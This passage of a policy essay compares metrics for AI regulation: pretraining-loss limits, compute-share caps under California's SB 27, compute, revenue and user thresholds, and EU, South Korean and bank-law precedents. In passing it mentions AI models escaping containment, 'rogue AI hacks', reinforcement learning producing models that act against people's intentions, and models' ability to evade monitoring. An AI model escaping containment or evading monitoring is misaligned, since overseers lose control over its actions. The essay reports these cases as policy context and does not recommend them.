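Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains, and so stay within a limit while giving up almost nothing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, he also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

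A common limit would also require every laboratory to use the same test. Each now measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favors slowing it.

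Larsen and colleagues worry more about developers gaming the loss limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues also point to an overhang, in which researchers would keep finding better algorithms that the limit kept out of use. A company that broke the limit, or a thief, could then use them all at once.

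Larsen and colleagues conclude that the proposal would be good but less good than other ways of pacing. Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem, so all sides agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete, but they disagree about whether it would still help. Larsen and colleagues say it would, because it would set a standard that companies could later extend. But they also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on loss alone would come too late to prevent what they fear most, and Kaplan's concern about pushing work into reinforcement learning would be the stronger consideration.

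Loss is more useful as a reported figure than as a legal limit. A developer has less reason to distort a number that carries no automatic penalty, and a sudden change in the trend can prompt questions, as OpenAI's figures did.

### Measuring the share of compute that goes to capabilities

SB 27's cap depends on knowing how a company divides its compute. The bill would have companies report the split between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, had proposed a more detailed version in November. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips to a single unit, classify each job by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to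 verify. Their invented example shows a company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year.

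A law can cap the share of chips that a covered company devotes to research, but it can't use that share to decide which companies to cover. A start-up with 1,000 chips might devote 90% of them to research and have no effect on the frontier, while a large company that devotes 15% of its two million chips uses 300,000 for research. SB 27 therefore needs the spending test to select companies before the cap applies.

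The hardest part is defining capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any computing that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms, producing training data, and running AI agents that help with either. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say a definition should still work when companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything a company does would meet both conditions. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to the models, which spreads power and information more widely. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up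 progress.

The drawback of that preference is that much safety research also makes models more useful, so under a tight cap it would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same chips. Casper and colleagues wanted to exempt safety work from compute thresholds so that developers would not save money by doing less of it. A broad definition of capabilities restores the incentive to cut any safety work that also improves capabilities. SB 27's power to require a minimum amount of safety computing could offset this if regulators counted such work toward the minimum.

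Companies have begun to disclose some of these figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and measures how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

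A binding cap would need stronger checks, because a company could rent chips it doesn't report or mislabel how it uses its own. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller online version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. They also want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabeled a tenth of the compute outside that category, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If it had mislabeled 2%, the chance would be about 45%, and a reader would still have to recognize the project as mislabeled.

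## What goes wrong when one metric serves several aims?

SB 27 uses research spending to select companies and a share of compute to restrain them, because neither metric could serve both purposes. Lawmakers have often used a single number for several purposes. Senator Wiener first presented 10^26 operations as a sign both that a company was rich and that its models were new. Economists explained in the 1950s why using one number for several aims tends to go wrong.

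### Tinbergen's rule

Jan Tinbergen's *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) set out the rule that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. A target is a value the government wants to reach, such as 2% inflation, and an instrument is something it can set directly, such as a tax rate.

An electric shower with one tap has the same problem. The heater runs at constant power, so opening the tap gives more water but makes it colder. Anyone who chooses the flow has also chosen the temperature, and will get both right only by luck. In the simplest mathematical case, one instrument *x* moves two targets in fixed proportions:

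*y*₁ = *a*₁*x* and *y*₂ = *a*₂*x*

Once the government sets *x* to get the *y*₁ it wants, *y*₂ is fixed at (*a*₂/*a*₁) × *y*₁, even if the government wants a different value. A second instrument solves the problem unless it moves the two targets in the same proportion as *x* does.

One metric can serve several aims when the quantities those aims target rise and fall together. This was roughly true of AI in 2023. Only rich companies could pay for the largest training runs, those runs produced the most capable models, and the most popular chatbots used those models. A compute threshold therefore picked out nearly the same few companies for every purpose.

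Anthropic still relied on this overlap when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It approved of exempting smaller companies because they were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. A single exemption addresses both the concern about danger and the concern about compliance costs only while small companies' models are weak.

Unlike a tax rate, which sets a quantity, a threshold sorts companies into two groups, those the rule covers and those it doesn't. A single threshold produces only one covered group, so it can't match three aims that each call for a different group.

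### Five invented developers

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Users | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | 500 million | Yes |
| B | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | 100,000 | Yes |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | None | None | Yes |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | $100 million | 200 million | No |
| E | 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million | 1 million | No |

Company A is very large. B is a small company with an efficient and dangerous model. C is funded by investors and has released nothing. D runs a very popular app on a modest model, and E used a lot of compute on a model that turned out to be harmless.

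Suppose a legislature has three aims: to burden only large firms, which means covering developer A alone; to cover dangerous models, which means covering A, B and C; and to cover wide use, which means covering A and D. For each aim, the table counts an error for every developer that a compute threshold wrongly covers or wrongly leaves out.

| Cut-off | Covered | Errors: only large firms | Errors: dangerous models | Errors: wide use |
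|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^26 | A, C, E | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10^25 | A, B, C, E | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A threshold of 10^26, for example, burdens C and E, which are both small. It misses B's dangerous model and covers E's harmless one. If the aim is to regulate wide use, it gets three cases wrong, since it covers C and E and misses D.

Lowering the cut-off from 10^26 to 10^25 covers B, which improves the danger column but worsens the other two. No cut-off brings all three columns to zero. To cover D, the legislature would have to set the cut-off below 3 × 10^24, which would cover everyone.

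The highest cut-off makes the fewest errors, 3 against 7 and 8, but this count treats missing a weapon-capable model as no worse than requiring some needless paperwork. Suppose missing a dangerous model is *w* times as bad as any other error. The totals become 2*w* + 1 at 3 × 10^26, *w* + 6 at 10^26, and 8 at 10^25. The lowest cut-off has the smallest total when *w* is above 3.5, the highest has it when *w* is below 3.5, and the middle one never does. This result depends on invented figures, but it's a reason to be suspicious of a cut-off that everyone accepts as a compromise.

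Adding more thresholds on the same metric doesn't help much. With a separate compute threshold for each aim, the legislature could identify the large firms without error, but it would still make at least one error on danger and at least one on wide use. Any compute threshold low enough to cover B also covers E, and any threshold low enough to cover D covers everybody.

Using a different metric for each aim avoids these errors, provided each aim has its own duties. A revenue threshold of $500 million covers only A, a capability test covers A, B and C, and a threshold of 100 million users covers A and D. Bommasani and colleagues allow for separate duties when they list disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate interventions that may need thresholds.

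If all three aims depend on the same duty, adding metrics won't resolve the conflict over B, because B either has to carry out the duty or doesn't. The legislature has to decide whether sparing a small firm matters more than covering a dangerous model.

### The dispute over 10^25

Legislators and companies argued for much of 2026 about moving from the middle row of that table to the bottom one. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and what its co-founder McCandlish disclosed about its training runs supports the complaint that 10^26 misses capable models. He added that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now calls SB 53's failure to cover the OpenAI incident a mistake.

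David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, is the best-known opponent of the lower figure. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on November 30 that the threshold's costs would reach smaller firms and independent developers, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb them more easily. The article puts the cut-off at about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models.

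Sacks is right about a rule that uses compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million chip-hours at the rate Meta's chips achieved on Llama 3.1 405B, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. A start-up can raise that in one funding round. The comparison with 10^27 is weaker because it measures how far the cut-off is from the largest models, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the most capable models can be much closer to it.

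Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends covering a developer only if it builds models that need more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) also considered developer size separately from compute. It combined compute and cost with test results, revenue and research spending, and exempted start-ups by revenue or research spending.

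The leaked bill grew out of the June framework. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calls the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 counted five companies that currently meet both of the framework's conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (*Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序*, 2026).

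Of the invented developers, the framework would cover A, and C if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research, but B and E would drop out. The size condition therefore addresses Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but it does so by excluding B. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing in the framework that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense once dangerous models take less compute to train.

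Once a size condition determines which companies the law covers, the compute threshold mostly determines which of their models it covers. Lowering that threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then bring in more Claude models without changing whether the law covers a start-up. Congress could use the two metrics to satisfy both Anthropic, which is mainly worried about models inside large companies, and Sacks, who is worried about small companies.

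Part of Sacks's objection still holds. He said the draft would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley, and the framework adjusts its $500 million figure for inflation but not for industry growth. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples every year would reach $500 million in about two years. It could afford lawyers by then, so covering it would not be very unfair.

Loose definitions are a bigger worry. "AI-derived revenue" might include all the sales of an ordinary accounting program that has gained a chatbot. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B might also count as developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, because Meta used almost four times that many to train the original. If a court read both terms broadly, the law would cover many large software companies that have never trained a frontier model. Congress could prevent this by counting only the operations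 a company performs itself, plus those it uses to train any teacher model.

虎嗅网 also objects that the rule protects the five companies from challengers. A rival that crosses the threshold needs safety staff, outside evaluators and a reporting system, which the incumbents already have. David Sacks made a broader version of this charge in August, when he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees. The barrier looks modest, since even a $5 million compliance bill would be 1% of sales for a rival with $500 million in revenue.

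The complaint about start-ups is stronger against California's AB 1. That bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and apply its size test only to the upper tier of duties, so B, C and E would all have lower-tier duties. If AB 1 keeps those duties as light as SB 53's, a company of B's size could meet them.

### A harm figure with two jobs

Anthropic's draft federal bill also reuses SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) for a different purpose. SB 53 uses them mainly to define which risks large developers must write about, while the draft bill uses them to determine when the government may ask a court to stop a model. Cimino said the figures came directly from California law.

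There is no reason to expect the same figure to suit both uses, because the reasons for setting it high or low differ. Writing about a risk is a small burden on a company, so a reporting law can set a low figure. Stopping a model that millions of people use is drastic, which is a reason for a higher figure, but it must still be low enough for the government to act before a disaster.

The draft sets conditions beyond the figure. According to 虎嗅网, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and no publicly disclosed AI incident has met that standard. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Mowshowitz thinks the figures were too high even before the summer's incidents and describes them as a compromise between industry and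 people worried about AI. Cimino agreed it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

### Total assets in American bank law

Bank regulation has a longer record of using one measure of size to represent both the danger a firm poses and how much regulation it can bear. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in total assets, including stress tests and plans for an orderly failure. A bigger bank would do more damage if it failed, and could also pay for more compliance staff.

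Mid-size banks objected on both grounds. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told the Senate in 2015 that banks like his didn't present systemic risks and that the stricter standards would divert resources from lending. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, though it let the Federal Reserve apply some standards to banks with more than $100 billion. The Fed then sorted large banks into four categories, using size and other indicators, such as reliance on short-term wholesale funding.

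Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later, and it fell into the least strict of the four regulatory categories. On March 9, 2023, its customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. That weekend the government guaranteed all its deposits under an exception for systemic risk, although the bank was below the $250 billion threshold.

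Size had been a poor guide to how risky this bank was. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published its review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had been slow to see the problems and to force the bank to fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review also attributed the failure partly to the Fed's lighter rules after the 2018 law and a less assertive style of supervision. Under those rules, the bank would not have faced its first full stress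 test until 2024. Barr wrote that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would likely have made the bank more resilient.

This is good evidence that raising the threshold contributed to the problem, but it is no evidence that the change was the main cause. Supervisors already knew about many of the weaknesses, so a lower threshold alone might have produced more findings without changing the outcome.

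Congress could have used a separate metric for each aim, with total assets deciding which banks got simpler paperwork and the share of uninsured deposits deciding which needed extra cash in reserve. Silicon Valley Bank might then have filed shorter forms and still held more cash. California's legislators mixed the same two aims when they raised SB 53's revenue threshold. The change relieved mid-size developers of costs, but it also excused them from publishing how they assess catastrophic risks, regardless of what their models could do.

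The bank case also illustrates that an extra metric helps only if it measures the danger that the existing ones miss. The Fed was already using several indicators besides size, but none of them moved Silicon Valley Bank into a stricter category. The review criticized the new rules for making supervision more complex.

### When one metric is enough

A single metric has advantages. A developer can compare one figure with one cut-off and know, often a year ahead, whether the law applies, which helps it budget and reassure investors. The regulator has only one quantity to define and audit. Each additional metric needs its own definition and records, and is another thing lawyers can dispute.

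Tinbergen's rule also assumes that a government can set its instruments accurately and knows what they do. A capability test that experts don't trust hardly meets those conditions. Adding it to a law would nominally satisfy the rule while replacing a crude but predictable threshold with disputes about test design. Revenue is a more useful addition because it shows roughly what a firm can afford.

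The case for a single metric is strongest when the duties it triggers are light. Suppose a compute threshold covers 50 developers that the rule's purpose doesn't concern. If each has to file a notice that costs $20,000, the total waste is $1 million, which is probably less than the cost of a testing program to exclude them. If each has to pay $1 million for an independent audit, the waste is $50 million, and a second metric is very likely worth having. This calculation leaves out the risk from dangerous models that the threshold misses, and lighter duties don't reduce that risk.

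President Biden's executive order used a single metric well, because its reporting requirement had one main purpose, early notice, and companies only had to provide information. SB 1047 attached much heavier duties to the same compute figure, so an error in coverage would have done far more harm.

Before choosing a single threshold, a legislature can check whether its aims cover the same developers. Its staff could list the known developers and mark which ones each aim should cover, as in the example of developers A to E. Because so few companies are at the frontier, this would take days rather than months, although the staff would have to guess at some training runs and at the abilities of unreleased models. If the lists differ by one company, the legislature may do better to accept the error or name an exception. But if they differ as much as they do for A to E, moving the threshold will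 only change which aim it fails to serve.

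## How can a law combine metrics and keep them current?

When a legislature's aims call for covering different groups of developers, lawmakers usually combine metrics. They can apply a rule to developers that meet every condition or to those that meet any one, sort developers into tiers with different duties, or presume that a rule applies and let an official correct mistakes. The thresholds in any of these designs will go out of date, so someone will need both the power and a reason to update them.

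### AND rules and OR rules

An AND rule covers a developer that meets all of its conditions, and an OR rule covers one that meets any of them. If a rule joins SB 53's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, with AND, it covers only A, the giant, among the five invented developers. If it joins them with OR, it also covers C (the investor-funded laboratory with a dangerous model) and E (whose large model is harmless). Neither rule covers B, which has a small, dangerous model, or D, which has a popular app, because both companies are below both thresholds.

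Suppose a legislature has two tests for dangerous models, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly covers 10% of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent, a law that covers only models meeting both tests (an AND rule) misses 19% of the dangerous models and wrongly covers 1% of the harmless ones. A law that covers models meeting either test (an OR rule) misses 1% and wrongly covers 19%. Real errors overlap, because a small, efficient company tends to be low on every measure of size. An OR rule would therefore miss more than 1%. An AND rule is still safer when the duties are expensive, and an OR rule is safer when missing a developer could be disastrous.

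Rules that apply only when every cut-off is met (AND rules) are easier to escape, because a developer only has to get below one of them. Coverage also shrinks if values on just one metric fall over time, as with SB 1047's cost condition.

OR rules fail when one of their conditions is a poor reason to impose the duties. In the example, the revenue condition adds no company that compute had not already covered, but in the real economy it would add every supermarket chain with $500 million in sales unless the law applied only to companies that train models. Cost and compute are better suited to an OR rule because a high value of either is a sign of a serious training project. Lawmakers can also put an OR rule inside an AND rule, as Anthropic's framework does by requiring a large training run and either high revenue or high research spending.

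### Tiers and presumptions

A tiered law gives some duties to every developer above a low cut-off and adds more above a higher one. Under SB 53, C and E would have light duties and A the full set. Tiers make classification mistakes less harmful, because a developer in the wrong tier still has some duties and the state knows it exists.

The usual error in a tiered law is to attach a duty to the wrong tier. C has a dangerous model, but California's lower tier would not require it to publish an assessment of the danger, because legislators tied that duty to revenue. Tiers work better when the lower one produces the evidence that decides who enters the upper one. If the law used compute to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide who must adopt safeguards, C would move up and E would stay where it was.

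A rebuttable presumption covers every developer above the cut-off unless the developer proves that it should be exempt. Lawmakers often also let officials add developers below the cut-off. With a presumption at 10^25 operations, A, B, C and E start out covered. E can then seek an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, and an official can add D because 200 million people use its app.

Of the four designs, only this one can sort all five correctly for both danger and wide use, but it depends on people making good decisions in time. Getting E out requires test results and lawyers. D stays out until an official notices it, gathers evidence and is willing to defend the decision to include it in court.

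### The EU's presumption, step by step

The EU's AI Act uses this kind of presumption to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only the developers of these models have substantial risk-management duties. They must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

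Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler called this presumption the most concrete of the routes, and it is the one a developer can most easily apply to its own models.

Under *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that has budgeted 3 × 10^25 operations for a training run already knows it will meet the condition, so the deadline can pass before the model exists.

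When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, which has the best access to the model.

It is less clear what the developer has to prove. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a developer can argue that its model has fallen behind, which is how the Center for Data Innovation describes the rebuttal. But the Act defines systemic risk separately, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model must meet that definition too. A developer might therefore concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk.

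Each year it gets easier to argue that an existing model is no longer at the cutting edge, even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-4 was one of the most advanced models in 2023 and is far from that now. Exempting such a model makes sense if the law targets cutting-edge models, but not if it targets dangerous ones.

For models below 10^25, the Commission can use its power of designation. Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

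- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only one of the seven criteria is about compute, so the Commission could designate a small model because it scores well on tests, or a modest one because it is popular. The annex doesn't say how much weight each criterion carries. That lets the Commission respond to unexpected cases, but a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be designated. A developer whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

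Independent scientists can prompt a designation, though the European Commission makes the decision. Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51.

The Commission can also change the rules themselves. Article 51 lets it amend the compute threshold, and Article 52 lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. It does both through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

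### What the EU has used by late 2026

The presumption is the part in regular use. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Rebuttals are harder for outsiders to follow, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category but not the arguments it has accepted for excluding others.

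The alert system could not have worked for most of that time. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By late November the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the panel's plans but mentions no qualified alert or designation.

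The Commission had not changed the threshold either, which was still 10^25 in August 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), from the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarized an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update.

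France and Germany want to raise the EU's compute threshold, while Anthropic and the supporters of AB 1 want to lower California's to the EU's current level. Both positions have some merit because they serve different purposes. But raising a compute threshold is a poorly targeted way to help local firms. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations by about mid-2025 and gave compute figures for 25 of them. Of those 25, an EU threshold of 10^26 would exclude two models by the French company Mistral and 21 others, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would still be covered. Lighter duties for small firms would help Mistral without also easing the rules for its much larger American rivals.

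### Separate metrics for separate duties in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, uses different metrics for different duties. Parliament left the numbers to an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a new law.

Under the decree's AND rule, the safety duties apply only to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks with a wide and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

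A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year

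An OR rule suits the duty to have a local address, which is cheap to meet and exists so that the government has somebody to contact. Revenue and users both indicate that a company does enough business for the government to need a contact, whereas compute would be a poor trigger for this duty. Revenue and users would not suit the safety duties.

The two rules can still leave a gap. If developer C released its model in South Korea, it could have safety duties from the first day because it used 2 × 10^26 operations. But it would not have to appoint anyone the ministry could ask about those duties, because it had no revenue or users in the previous year. A fourth condition, covering any foreign company with safety duties, would close the gap.

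The AND rule for safety may also be too narrow. When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model met the rule's conditions. Epoch AI had estimated Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the cut-off. Either the two extra conditions had excluded Grok-3 or the officials didn't accept the estimate. The conditions are vague enough that a company could decide for itself whether its model meets them, without telling anyone.

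### How fixed cut-offs age

A fixed compute cut-off covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) uses Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to project how releases will be spread across amounts of training compute, then counts those above each cut-off. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

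Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, builds its forecast in three steps. It first projects the largest training run each year from investment, the computing each dollar buys and the length of the run, which together imply growth of about 4.6-fold a year. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. Finally it draws the expected number of models from that distribution and counts how many exceed each cut-off. The results depend heavily on the scenario:

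| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The two forecasts broadly agree, but that is weak confirmation because they use the same data. Both also predate Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs. If other leading developers have become as efficient as Anthropic, the true count for early 2027 may be closer to the conservative figure.

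A regulator's workload also depends on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted every refined version separately would cover several times as many models. But 235 models might come from 15 companies, which a regulator that deals mainly with companies could probably manage.

A growing number of models above a cut-off doesn't by itself show that the cut-off is too low. But if the law aims to identify the most advanced models, the cut-off should rise along with the largest training runs. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, a cut-off of 10^26 operations set in October 2023 would have reached almost 10^28 by October 2026.

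If the law aims to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, the cut-off should fall as algorithms improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Over the same three years, a cut-off of 10^26 would have fallen to between 1.7 × 10^25 and 6.7 × 10^23. An official told only to keep the number "current" could justify raising or lowering it by a factor of 100.

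### A cut-off relative to the largest model

A law aimed at the most advanced models could set its threshold with a formula instead of a fixed number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would rise each year. A regulator could plan its staffing around the steadier count, and legislators would not have to vote on a new threshold.

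But one company's decision can move the cut-off for everybody else. Before February 2025, the largest training run with a figure in Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25, so the formula would have set the cut-off at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would then have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen below the cut-off, although nothing about them had changed. A law could reduce this effect by keeping a covered model under the rules for, say, two years after its release.

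The formula also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, which is often a trade secret. More seriously, it favors efficient developers. If the largest run is now about 10^27 operations, the cut-off would be 10^26, which would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, but it avoids this flaw because it compares what models can do. It has the usual difficulties of capability tests instead.

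### Who changes the numbers

Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to provide ways to replace a metric and to update its value. The EU's delegated powers allow both. California's Department of Technology can recommend both from January 2027, but only the legislature can act on its advice.

The European Commission has had the power to change the EU's compute threshold since August 2024 but had not used it two years later, even though governments and experts were asking for a revision. California's legislators have moved faster without any delegated power, although the EU's procedure is much faster on paper. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, with its lower compute figure, before the department's first recommendation was due. Earlier in 2026, the legislature had removed a user threshold from the AI Transparency Act with immediate effect.

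One comparison doesn't prove that legislatures are quicker. California had just seen a series of alarming incidents and had a governor who wanted stronger rules, and AB 1 may still fail. But the EU's delay suggests that a power to update is of little use without a deadline. A law could require the Commission to decide by a set date each year and to publish its reasons if it leaves the figure unchanged.

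Delegation also changes who bargains over the threshold. SB 53's revenue figure rose during public amendments, and committee reports listed the changes and the opponents. Pressure on an agency is harder to see, and much of what outsiders know about the Commission's plans comes from reporters who obtained internal documents. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how thresholds change, since a developer planning a training run in March needs to know which cut-off will apply when it ends in September. An official could meet that need by announcing a new figure six months ahead and applying it only to training runs that start afterward.

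The February note put the compute figure ahead of the systemic-risk criteria, which shows what officials find easy to update. Changing a number is simpler than deciding how to weigh test scores against user counts, but it can't fix a metric that has stopped tracking capability. If efficient training has weakened the link between compute and danger, the postponed work on the criteria is probably more important.

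Some thresholds can be updated without an official's judgment. The Digital Services Act ties its user threshold to the EU's population, which statisticians already count, but there is no comparable public count of training compute.

### When companies decide whether they are covered

All of these designs fail if a company can wrongly decide that the law doesn't apply to it without ever having to explain why. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-studied example. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which under the city's rules broadly means that the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor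 or overrules the other evidence.

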